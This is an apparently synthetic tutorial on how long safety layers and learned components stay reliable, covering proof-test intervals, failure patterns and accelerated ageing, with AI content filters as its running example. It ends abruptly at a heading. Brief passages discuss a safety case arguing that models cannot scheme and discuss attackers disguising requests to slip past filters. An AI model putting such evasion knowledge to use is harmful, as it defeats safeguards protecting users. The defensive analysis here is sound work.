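# How long a learned component or safety layer can be relied on before it is reassessed

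## What a reliability interval is and what brings it to an end

A company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a poison. The filter passes its tests in January. When must the company test it again?

Engineers have long faced the same question about fire alarms, aircraft engines and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. They answer it with a *reliability interval*: the time, amount of use or set of conditions within which a claim about reliability holds. When the interval ends, somebody has to reassess the device by testing or reviewing it again and deciding whether to keep it. The filter is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Like the fire alarm, it is also a *safety layer*, meant to limit harm when something else fails.

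Outside reviewers have begun to ask AI developers for such intervals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers find out how long the developer considers its safety case valid, and why. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In the case under review, Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against people.

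### The basic terms

*Reliability* is a probability that always applies to a particular period and setting. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. For language models, the paper replaces the time with a number of future tasks. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives a hardware example. About 30% of fuel pumps of a certain type fail within 4,000 hours of use, so the pump's reliability over 4,000 hours is about 0.7.

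A *demand* is an occasion on which a component has to act. For the filter, each dangerous request is one demand. Assessors have some freedom in deciding what counts as one demand. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of language models working together, counts one complete input to the whole workflow. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that settling one billing dispute may take several turns of conversation. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the component fails on a given demand. A filter that lets through 3 of every 100 dangerous requests has a pfd of 0.03.

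The pfd suits devices that operate only when needed, but for equipment that runs all the time engineers prefer the *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per unit of time or use among units that still work. Suppose 1,000 pumps are working at the start of a 720-hour month, and two fail while running continuously that month. The failure rate is roughly 2 per 720,000 pump-hours. The calculation excludes pumps that failed in earlier months.

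A *hidden failure* is one that nobody notices until a demand or a test reveals it, like a flat battery in a smoke alarm. Safety layers are prone to hidden failures because they rarely have to act. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines illustrated the danger in their 1978 study of airline maintenance, which is still influential. Suppose two independent parts each have a 1% chance of failing on a given flight. If both work at take-off, both will fail on about one flight in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance of being left with neither rises to one in 100. Engineers look for hidden failures with periodic *proof tests*, and a simple formula relates the interval between tests to the probability of failure on demand (pfd) they need.

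Learned components have hidden failures too. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) examines systems that estimate a speaker's age from their voice. One of the three failures occurred in sending audio to the model, and checking that the transmitted data decoded to the intended audio would have caught it immediately.

The last term is the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a component meets in real use. It matters because the pfd depends on it. To get the pfd, one multiplies the share of each kind of demand by the chance of failure on that kind and adds up the results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of dangerous requests arrive in plain English, where the filter misses 1%, and 5% arrive in some code, where it misses 40%. Then

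$$\text{pfd} = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.0295.$$

### How to state an interval, and what follows when it ends

A reliability interval can be set by calendar time, by amount of use, or by a named event. For example, a company might promise to retest its filter by 1 July, after the next million requests, or as soon as anyone updates the underlying model.

Calendar time is easy to convert into hours of use when everyone uses the component at the same rate. NIST's typical pump runs 800 hours a year, so it reaches 4,000 hours in five years, but a pump in a taxi that runs 3,200 hours a year gets there in fifteen months. Nowlan and Heap describe how airlines log both flying hours and the number of flights, because an engine is under far more strain in take-off and climb than in cruise.

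Events are the natural unit for measuring a reliability interval in software, but the user may not see them. A company that rents its model from a provider does not control it, and the provider can replace it without notice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* therefore advises treating certification as perishable. A safety validation describes one model endpoint (the address at which the provider serves the model) on one date. So a compliance claim should name the endpoint and the date, and the deployer should repeat the test on a schedule as a fallback for changes that nobody announces.

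*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines the two by having a person review the evidence when its period runs out or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. The response to a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component. If the evidence depends critically on the component, a patch calls for a review, a minor change calls for a retest, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. If it depends less on the component, the responses are milder. These rules are illustrative defaults that are not based on measurements. *R-BED* acknowledges that it does not model how many small patches add up, and it leaves adopters to set their own limit.

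When an interval ends, the owner usually retests the component, which has not necessarily failed, and can then extend the interval, repair the component, or retire it. Extensions tend to be cautious where lives are at stake. Nowlan and Heap recall that the US aviation regulator once let airlines lengthen the interval between engine overhauls by at most 100 hours at a time, with at least three months between extensions. Repairing a learned component often means retraining it, which produces a new model that the earlier test results do not describe. *R-BED* treats every such improvement as a new claim that needs its own evidence. It also allows the owner to restrict the system to fewer users or narrower tasks while the evidence is incomplete.

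A retest can also be inconclusive. Zhao gives a hypothetical customer-service model that must fail seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%. The model may well be good enough, but the evidence does not show that it is, so under Zhao's rule the company cannot accept it on these results.

### Five reasons an interval ends

The oldest reason is physical wear. An aircraft tyre loses tread with each landing, and cracks grow in metal under repeated load. Testers can measure how fast this happens and set a limit before the part becomes dangerous.

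Software does not wear out. Given the same input and the same internal state, a frozen program fails either every time or never. Zhao attributes the uncertainty to the assessor not knowing which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will occur in the future. The weights of a trained model (the numbers that fix its behaviour) do not wear out either, so a copy from January is identical in December. Many models add randomness when they generate text, but that randomness does not grow with age.

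The second reason is that a program's internal state can change while it runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that, for software with memory, success may depend on the whole sequence of inputs since the last restart. They confine their method to language models that begin each task in a fresh session, because in a long conversation earlier outcomes affect later ones. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly notes that the stored memory of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, may accumulate stale assumptions. These changes look like ageing from the outside, but unlike tyre wear, a restart or a cleared memory can undo them.

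Third, the world around the component may move. Go back to the invented filter and let the share of coded requests rise from 5% to 20%. The pfd becomes $0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.088$, about three times the old value, and nobody has touched the filter. Real models are sensitive enough for this to matter. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test nine times in ten would see about 87% correct answers; with the proportions reversed, about 59%. (The mixes are assumed for illustration. Nobody measured them in use.)

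The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why such *drift* affects learned components more than one might expect. Training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. This often happens when a medical imaging system moves from the university hospital that supplied its training data to a hospital with a different mix of patients. A system in an open world also encounters new things, such as an unfamiliar disease or type of vehicle, and the National Academies conclude that it needs a standing process to detect them, collect data on them and retrain. The right answer can also change, since a question about an ordinary solvent may become dangerous to answer after someone publishes a new way to misuse the solvent.

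Attackers are a harder case of the same problem because they choose their inputs in response to the defence. Once they learn that coded requests get through, they can send only those, which raises the invented filter's pfd to 0.40. An interval based on last month's average traffic offers little protection against this. Zhao warns that the risk from adaptive attackers may not follow the sampling model behind a reliability estimate, and asks for worst-case analysis alongside the estimate.

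The fourth reason an interval ends is a change to the component. For language models, Zhao's list of what the component includes has the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), document retrieval, filters, caching and request routing. Some changes are ones the developer is working towards, which the review of DeepMind's safety case raises as a fundamental concern. The case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer has a strong incentive to build them, and doing so would end the interval.

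In the fifth case the component and its surroundings stay the same, but the evidence supports only a limited amount of future use. *R-BED* gives the standard counts for tests without a single failure. At 95% confidence, 29 failure-free trials show that the failure probability is below 0.10. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes 299 trials, and below 0.001 takes 2,995. These figures assume independent trials drawn from real operating conditions. Suppose the filter passed 299 such trials in January. Its failure probability could still be just under 0.01, and at that level the chance of no miss is about 90% over the next ten demands and 37% over the next hundred. The *confidence horizon*, which is the amount of future use over which a failure-free record supports a required probability of no mishap, can therefore be short.

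Whoever sets an interval has to ask which of these five comes first, and for learned components it is rarely wear. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that a stable classifier in a steady environment may keep its warrant for years, while an AI agent in a shifting market may need recertification every few weeks. These are expectations rather than measurements, but the difference is plausible because the two systems differ in their exposure to drift and updates. *Beyond Component Testing* adds that a claim made at release can go out of date even if the system never fails a release test, because the test no longer resembles how the system is used.

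### The bathtub curve and the airline study

The ageing of equipment is usually described with the *bathtub curve*, a plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high because units with manufacturing faults fail in the first weeks or months. It then drops and stays roughly constant for a long time, before climbing as materials wear out. NIST presents this as the curve for most products.

United Airlines had been lengthening the time between overhauls, and it plotted failure against age for many aircraft components to check that reliability did not suffer. Nowlan and Heap found that the plots fell into six patterns. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists the share for each pattern, but wrongly calls these shares of failures when they are shares of item types.

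| How the chance of failure moves with age | Share of item types | Could an age limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| High at first, then flat, then wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% | Possibly |
| Flat or slowly rising, then wear-out | 2% | Possibly |
| Slow rise, no distinct wear-out age | 5% | Usually not |
| Low when new, quick rise, then flat | 7% | No |
| Flat throughout | 14% | No |
| High at first, then flat or very slowly rising | 68% | No |

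The last three rows add up to the 89% of item types for which the study found no wear-out zone. Only 6% showed pronounced wear-out, mostly simple parts such as tyres and brake pads. Complex items fail in many ways and at different ages, so their failures don't cluster around a single age.

The conflict with NIST is partly one of scope. NIST's wear-out phase occurs only if units "remain in use long enough", and the most common airline pattern is a bathtub curve without the final rise in failure rate. Some parts may have left service before they reached that phase. Still, a maintenance planner who assumed the full bathtub curve for every aircraft part would have been wrong about most of them.

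Whether replacing an old unit improves reliability depends on how the failure rate changes with age. Let $R(t)$ be the probability that a new unit survives to age $t$. A unit that has already reached age $a$ survives a further time $s$ with probability $R(a+s)/R(a)$. If the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, then $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$ and the ratio is $e^{-\lambda s}$, which doesn't depend on $a$. An old unit is then as reliable as a new one, and replacing it has no benefit. Replacement does help with NIST's fuel pump, because its failure rate rises with age. By NIST's figures, a new pump has about a 3% chance of failing in its first year, while a five-year-old pump has about a 10.5% chance of failing in its sixth. If the rate falls with age, replacing a proven unit with a new one makes failure more likely.

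Even a slow rise in failure risk with age may not justify an age limit. Nowlan and Heap analyzed a Boeing 737 engine with this pattern. Removing every engine at 2,000 hours would prevent about 136 failures per million flying hours, but it would also send about 302 working engines to the workshop. They concluded, in a sentence quoted by WBDG, an online guide to building design, that a policy based only on a maximum age would do little or nothing to reduce the failure rate, whatever age was chosen.

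Model weights do not wear out, so age alone is no reason to replace them. If the company retires its January filter in December only because it is eleven months old, it replaces a component that has a track record with one that has none, and the new filter may have early failures of its own. Better reasons would be that the requests have changed, that memory has built up in the running system, or that the tests no longer cover how the company intends to use the filter.

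## Probability models: how often to test a safety device that sits idle

An emergency shutdown valve on a gas pipeline stands open for years and has to close only if the pressure rises too far. If it seizes in the meantime, nobody notices, because an open valve looks the same whether or not it can still close. So operators close it now and then to check that it still moves. A short calculation shows how often they need to do this.

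### From a failure rate to a test interval

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of hidden failures that would stop the valve from closing. Suppose a proof test at time zero finds the valve working. The chance that it has failed by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t.$$

The approximation holds while $\lambda t$ is small, and Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, accept it below 0.1. The chance of a dead valve therefore climbs in nearly a straight line until the next test at time $T$, when technicians repair whatever they find and the climb starts again from zero. An emergency can fall anywhere in the interval, so engineers take the average:

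$$\text{pfd}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T F(t)\,dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A quicker argument also gives the average unavailability of about $\lambda T/2$. A fault arises in a given test interval with probability of about $\lambda T$. On average it arises halfway through, so it lasts for half the interval.

A valve with 2 hidden failures per million hours and a yearly test ($T$ = 8,760 hours) has an average pfd of 0.0088, so it would fail to close in about one emergency out of 114. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, note that the average pfd is also the mean share of time for which the device is out of action, here 77 hours a year. Those hours are very unevenly spread. For the same rate and interval, they calculate that about 56 yearly tests go by before one finds a failure, and that the fault will have lasted about six months on average.

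The formula needs several assumptions:

- The failure rate is constant, so an old valve is no more likely to seize than a new one.
- Testing and repair take almost no time, or the plant stands still meanwhile.
- The test reveals every hidden fault.
- The repair leaves the valve as good as new.
- Emergencies are rare compared with tests, and their timing has nothing to do with the state of the valve.

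These may not hold even for an ordinary valve. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve deep in a subsea well. The operator has to hire a rig to repair it, which takes a month, and if the well keeps producing without protection, the wait adds 0.0058 to the pfd. Testing also takes time. If the pipeline valve is unavailable for eight hours during each test while the plant runs, its average pfd becomes $\lambda T/2 + 8/T$. This sum is smallest when $T$ is about 2,800 hours, or four months, and testing more often than that makes the protection worse.

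### Working back from a target

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions that rarely have to act into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the band of average pfd for each level. Rearranging the formula to $T = 2 \times \text{pfd}/\lambda$ gives the longest test interval that keeps the example valve inside each band.

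| Level | Average pfd | Longest interval for this valve |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 hours (about 6 weeks) |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100 hours (about 4 days) |

With a yearly test, the valve only just meets SIL 2. If the operator tested every second year, the pfd would double to 0.0175 and the valve would drop to SIL 1. SIL 3 is hard to reach by testing alone, because if each test removes protection for eight hours, testing every six weeks adds 0.008 to the pfd.

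The bands also apply to the whole safety function, which includes the pressure sensor and the electronics that signal the valve to close. When the pfds of these parts are small, the pfd of the whole function is roughly their sum. If the limit is 0.01 and the valve's pfd is 0.0088, only 0.0012 is left for the sensor and electronics.

### When the test finds only some of the faults

Real proof tests miss some faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE to its inspectors, gives several reasons. Firing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would show whether it works but also use it up. Other tests would expose workers to toxic material or cannot be done while the plant is running. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption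 that tests reveal every hidden fault overly optimistic for many applications.

Suppose the yearly test on the pipeline valve finds 70% of faults, and the other 30% stay until an overhaul every ten years. Each group has its own interval, so the average over the ten years is

$$0.7 \times \frac{\lambda \times 8{,}760}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{\lambda \times 87{,}600}{2} = 0.006 + 0.026 = 0.032.$$

This is nearly four times the old figure and well outside SIL 2. The 30% of faults that the yearly test misses now account for about four fifths of the pfd. The problem is easy to overlook because it takes years to develop. In a table by Green and Bell, a component has the same average pfd in its first year whether the test finds all the faults or half of them. After ten years, the average is 3.7 times as high with a test that finds 70% of faults as with one that finds them all.

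Repeating the incomplete test more often hardly helps. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve (with made-up failure rates) that operators can test fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its pfd is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months lowers this to 0.015, and doing so every hour would lower it only to 0.014. Of that 0.014, 0.002 comes from failures to close fully, which the part-way movement cannot reveal, and 0.012 comes from "other unknown failures", which it also misses. Similarly, more frequent incomplete tests cannot bring the pipeline valve's pfd below 0.026. To get it back into SIL 2, the operator would have to overhaul it at least every 17 months or find a yearly test that catches more than 98% of faults.

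Engineers estimate what share of failures a test catches by comparing the test with a list of known ways the device can fail. The 61508 Association does this for a shutdown valve, using data from an industry database, and arrives at 85%. The other 15% is internal leakage, which the test procedure does not check. But the 85% includes 18 percentage points for "other" failures, which the Association assumes a visual inspection would find. HSE's example instead counts its unknown failures among those the partial test misses. Doing the same would lower the Association's figure to 67%. HSE's choice seems safer, since it is hard to argue that a test catches a failure nobody has described.

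### Changing the interval in the light of experience

The failure rate in the formula is at first an estimate from a handbook or a manufacturer. Once the devices are in use, operators can count failures and correct the estimate. Hauge and Lundteigen's *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2008) explains how to do this for oil and gas installations. They wrote it for SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, which updated it in 2023.

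The basic estimate of the failure rate is the number of hidden failures divided by the total hours in service. A single valve that fails once in half a century provides almost no data on its rate, so operators pool data from similar devices. Under Hauge and Lundteigen's simple rule, an operator may consider doubling the test interval if the observed rate is less than half the rate assumed in the design and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. The operator must halve the interval if the observed rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above it.

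In one example, a plant has 800 smoke detectors with a design rate of 0.8 failures per million hours. Over two years the operator would expect about 11 hidden failures but finds only 2. The observed rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.45, so the operator may consider testing half as often.

Small groups of devices need a different treatment. In another example, 35 valves that release pressure in an emergency have one failure in three years. The observed rate is 1.1 per million hours, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 5.2, which includes the design rate of 2.9. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore combine the record with the design estimate. They give that estimate the weight of one failure in about 350,000 hours, and the valves themselves add one failure in 920,000 hours:

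$$\frac{1 + 1}{350{,}000 + 920{,}000} \approx 1.6 \text{ per million hours}.$$

The valves perform better than the design assumed, well enough to justify extending a 12-month test interval to 22 months. Hauge and Lundteigen round this down to 18. They round every change towards the old interval, never more than double it or cut it by more than half, and set an upper limit of 36 months. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) adds a second way to judge an interval, by comparing the pfd achieved in operation with the pfd the requirements allow.

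Green and Bell are more reluctant to act on good results, and note that operators generally change the reliability data only when experience is worse than assumed. That seems sensible where records are poor, because an unreported failure looks the same in the statistics as no failure. Hauge and Lundteigen share this concern, and ask operators to check that the records are complete and that the test can reveal all the faults before changing the test interval. They also warn against responding to every run of failures with more testing. If several pressure sensors failed because of the same calibration error, operators should find and remove the cause.

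### Two layers that fail together

Suppose the operator fits a second, identical valve on the same pipe, and either valve can stop the gas. Multiplying the two pfds gives $0.0088^2$, or about 0.00008. This is too low even if the valves fail independently. Technicians test both valves on the same day, so both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. Averaging the product of their failure probabilities over the test interval gives $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.0001.

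A shared cause makes a much bigger difference. Dirt in the gas can jam both valves, and a technician can make the same mistake on each. Lundteigen and Rausand use the *beta-factor model*, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each device's failures comes from causes that disable all the devices at once. With $\beta$ at 10%, the two valves have an average pfd of

$$\frac{(0.9\,\lambda T)^2}{3} + \frac{0.1\,\lambda T}{2} = 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096.$$

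This is about twelve times what multiplication gave. The second valve makes the protection nine times better instead of 114 times better, and further identical valves would add almost nothing, since shared causes already produce over 90% of the total. Testing the valves six months apart halves the time a shared fault lasts, because a technician who finds one valve jammed can check the other straight away.

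The combined effect of shared causes and incomplete tests can be large. The 61508 Association calculates that a system with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves cuts the risk by a factor of 717 when shared causes are included, but only 295 when incomplete tests are included as well.

Learned layers can fail together without any common part, because what is hard for one is often hard for another. Take again the invented filter with a pfd of 0.0295, which misses 1% of dangerous requests in plain English and 40% of the 5% that arrive in code. Now add a filter from a different developer with the same miss rates, and assume that within each kind of request the two make their mistakes independently. Multiplying the pfds gives 0.0009. The real figure is

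$$0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.40^2 = 0.0081,$$

which is nine times as high. If both developers had trained on the same examples, the filters might miss exactly the same requests, and then the second one would contribute nothing.

For this reason Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, want a monitor to share no failure modes with the model it monitors. They built monitors for a learned system that inspects welds in car parts at Renault. The monitors use simple rules to check whether each photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model to handle. In an independent evaluation, the monitors caught at least 90% of the degraded images but also raised many false alarms. Such a monitor can miss a bad weld in a clear photograph, but it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the model.

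### Does the formula work for a learned filter?

It works well for one kind of failure. Suppose an engineer releases a new version of a chatbot and accidentally routes its traffic around the filter. Every dangerous request then gets through until somebody notices. Sending a single known dangerous request as a test would reveal the fault, and reconnecting the filter would repair it completely. The same is true of a filter with its alarm threshold set to the wrong value, or the speech system that received corrupted audio.

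The filter's owner can test more often than the valve's owner, because each test takes only one request and doesn't interrupt protection. If configuration mistakes disable the filter twice a year (an invented rate), a weekly test gives an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.02, and an hourly test gives about 0.0001. These figures assume a constant rate, but configuration mistakes cluster around releases, so the owner should also run the test after every change.

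A chatbot's filter also differs from the valve in how often it is needed. HSE requires demands to be much rarer than tests, so that testers can find a fault before an emergency occurs, but a popular chatbot may receive dangerous requests every day. With twenty a day and a weekly test, a disconnected filter lets through about seventy on average before anyone reconnects it. People would notice a failed valve in the first emergency, but someone who got help with a poison is unlikely to report it. For devices needed this often, Green and Bell recommend measuring dangerous failures per hour instead of the pfd.

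The formula also leaves out the mistakes of a filter that is working normally. A valve that has just passed its test has a pfd near zero, but a filter that has just passed may still miss 3% of dangerous requests. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* recommends a different model for software that acts on demand. It treats each demand as a draw with the same fixed chance of failure throughout the product's life, however many demands there have been. A filter needs both models. With a fixed miss rate $p$ and disconnections at rate $\lambda$, its average pfd is roughly

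$$p + (1-p)\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $p$ at 0.03, even constant testing cannot push the total below 0.03. Only a better filter can.

The two kinds of failure may have the same average failure rate but very different consequences. Kaakai and Raffi argue that one wrong prediction should not cause a catastrophe in a well-designed system, because other parts catch it. They worry more about a model that goes wrong and stays wrong, which gives other parts time to fail as well. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, independently each time, the next picture almost certainly corrects the error. A camera that is blind 1% of the time has the same average failure rate, but it misses the pedestrian in every picture while it is blind.

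The distinction is less clear for a frozen model, since its errors on successive pictures of the same pedestrian are rarely independent. A deterministic filter that misses a request once will miss it every time. This is a single wrong output for an ordinary user who never sends the request again, but a persistent failure if an attacker saves the request and passes it on.

The proof-test model fails for new attacks. Suppose that in June someone invents a way to disguise dangerous requests. The January test set does not include it, so rerunning the test in July gives the same score as before. The test detects none of the resulting failures. Like faults that only the ten-yearly overhaul finds, they remain until someone checks more thoroughly, such as by hiring people to look for new attacks. Engineers can estimate a valve test's coverage from lists of known failures, but nobody can list attacks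 that have not been invented yet, so these all belong under "other".

Field records don't easily fill the gap either. The 800 smoke detectors fail independently, so two years of service gives 1,600 detector-years of evidence. A company that runs 800 copies of one filter can pool their disconnections in the same way. But the copies share the same weights and blind spots, so a new attack that works on one works on all of them at once. Attackers also undermine the assumption about timing, because they send more requests once they know the filter is failing.

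Standards writers are still working out how to treat such components. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers some classes of AI software, one of them only together with an additional specification, according to BSI, the British standards body. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the final text. The series will still leave most of the problem of attackers to others, since IEC, its publisher, notes that it sets no requirements of its own for malicious action beyond the analysis of hazards and risks.

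So a company needs at least two test intervals for its filter, unless a law or policy already fixes the dates. It can check every hour that the filter is connected and blocks a known dangerous request. Searching for new attacks costs far more and has to happen less often. The company cannot use the formula to calculate the interval for that search until someone has measured how quickly attack detectors lose accuracy on newer data.

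## Laboratory tests on hardware: accelerated ageing and life limits

The formula for test intervals starts from a failure rate, which nobody has yet observed for a new product, and waiting for failures usually takes too long. Builders of communications satellites, for example, may have eight months to test components that have to last 10 or 15 years (Escobar and Meeker, 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). Engineers therefore run *accelerated tests*. They use the product more heavily or in harsher conditions so that it fails sooner, then calculate how long it would last in normal use.

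### Heavier use and higher stress

The simplest way to accelerate ageing is to use the product more often. The median bearing in one washing machine lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. A laboratory that runs 16 loads a day reaches that number in about ten months. The test can give useful results within weeks, because some bearings fail early and it need not continue until they all do.

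This calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they follow each other. That isn't true of every product. A toaster that never cools between slices builds up heat, which can change how many slices it toasts before it fails. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Other products also deteriorate while idle, and a test that removes the idle time misses that damage.

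Many components already run all day, so the laboratory has to speed up ageing by raising the stress on them, usually through temperature, humidity, voltage or mechanical load. Each type of stress needs a formula that links it to the component's life. For voltage, engineers commonly use a power law. If life falls with the fifth power of the voltage (an invented exponent), doubling the voltage cuts the component's life to 1/32.

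Engineers also shake or heat prototypes until something breaks, only to find weaknesses. They work out the cause and change the design if the same failure could happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker warn against using such results to predict how long the product will last. They also cite a costly effort to remove a failure that could happen only under the high stress of the test.

### Heat and the Arrhenius formula

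Many components fail because of slow chemical changes, and heat speeds these up. In the late 1800s the chemist Svante Arrhenius found a formula for the rate of a simple reaction:

$$\text{rate} = \gamma_0\, e^{-E_a/(kT)}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $\gamma_0$ is a constant for the material. The *activation energy* $E_a$ is the minimum energy the reaction needs to get going, and engineers usually measure it in electronvolts (eV). In those units $1/k$ is 11,605. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the *acceleration factor*:

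$$AF = \exp\left[11{,}605 \times E_a \left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

A chip that normally runs at 55°C (328.15 K) might be tested in the laboratory at 125°C (398.15 K). If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is about 78, so a test of 1,000 hours (about six weeks) represents 78,000 hours of normal operation, or 8.9 years. At 0.5 eV the factor is 22, and the same test represents 2.6 years.

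| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 270 | 31 years |

The laboratory test is the same in every row. If 29 chips survive the 1,000 hours, the standard calculation for trials with no failures gives 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such chips fail within the equivalent period. But whether that period is 2.6 years or 8.9 years depends on the activation energy.

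Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at more than one temperature. If the chips last 2.9 times as long at 105°C as at 125°C, the activation energy is about 0.7 eV, and if they last 2.2 times as long, it is about 0.5 eV. A small test may not distinguish these two results, but the lifetimes they predict at 55°C differ by a factor of 3.5.

Sometimes engineers know a component's activation energy only as a range, based on past experience. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, the range for a power component held together with adhesive was 0.4 to 0.6 eV. Testing it at 120°C instead of its normal 50°C would speed up the ageing by a factor of 13 to 46.

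Much of the evidence about a product's reliability can come from conditions it will never meet. In another example, the makers of an electronic device wanted to know whether it would be reliable enough for 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10°C, its normal operating temperature. None of the 30 devices tested at 10°C failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C, and 14 of 15 at 80°C. Because all the failures occurred at least 30 degrees above the normal temperature, the estimate for 10°C depended on extending a fitted line down from the hotter groups.

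### How the extrapolation goes wrong

The formula works best when a single chemical step controls the process. Suppose the chip can fail in two ways, one with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the other with 0.3 eV. The test at 125°C is then equivalent to 8.9 years of use for the first but only nine months for the second. A chip could pass the test and still fail in its second year from the 0.3 eV process, which the test speeds up much less.

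High stress can also cause failures that normal use would not. Escobar and Meeker describe a study of LEDs at six temperatures and two levels of current. An LED counted as failed once its light fell to 60% of the starting level. None dimmed that much during the test, so the analysts extended each LED's downward trend to estimate when it would. At the harshest setting, 130°C with the higher current, a new kind of failure appeared. Engineers at first included these data and got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, which made the error easier to catch than if the estimates had been plausible.

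Even when a test produces the right kind of failure, the shape of the curve used to predict life in normal use may be uncertain. In a test of metal springs, the analysts estimated how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to fail in normal use. The standard curve for metal fatigue gave 900 million. A different curve, which was less plausible given the data but could not be ruled out, gave 84 million. The engineers' experience with similar springs supported the standard curve, so the choice rested partly on knowledge from outside the test.

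Accelerated tests usually reveal only the worst of these modelling errors, and they provide little information about conditions close to normal use, where the prediction has to be right. Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to keep the extrapolation short, prefer simple models, and check how much the answer changes when they vary uncertain assumptions. They also cite the engineer R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but thought that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". He also rejected the idea that a test is justified just because it is "the only game in town".

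By Evans's standard, the chip test's acceleration factor of 78 is too high. Testing at 89°C would reduce it to about 10, for an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The predictions for 0.5 and 0.7 eV would then differ by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.5, but the test would take almost eleven months instead of six weeks to cover the same 8.9 years.

### Metal fatigue and Miner's rule

Metal can crack from *fatigue*, which happens when a load far too small to break it at once is repeated often enough. Heating and cooling can also cause fatigue, because they make the metal expand and contract. For example, the heat of take-off can start cracks in the fan discs of jet engines.

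Fatigue is convenient to test because a machine can load a metal sample up to 50 times a second. At that speed, a million cycles take about five and a half hours, and 100 million take about 23 days. Engineers repeat the test at different loads and record how many cycles the metal survives at each.

In service a part meets a mixture of loads. *Miner's rule* adds up the damage by assuming that each cycle uses up a fixed fraction of the part's life:

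$$D = \frac{n_1}{N_1} + \frac{n_2}{N_2} + \cdots$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of cycles the part has been through at the first load, and $N_1$ is the number it would survive if that were the only load. The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1.

Take a bracket on an aircraft engine, with invented numbers. Each flight puts it through one large load at take-off, which it could survive 20,000 times, and four small ones, which it could survive 400,000 times. One flight uses up

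$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{4}{400{,}000} = 0.00006$$

of its life, so it should last about 16,700 flights. Now suppose an airline flies from short runways and needs more power at take-off, and the bracket can survive the larger load only 10,000 times. It would last about 9,100 flights. A limit that is safe for one airline may be much too long for another.

Miner's rule ignores the order of loads. One heavy load can change how fast a crack grows afterwards, so real parts can fail when the sum is well above or below 1. This is one reason to divide the result by a safety factor before relying on it.

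### When to retire an engine disc

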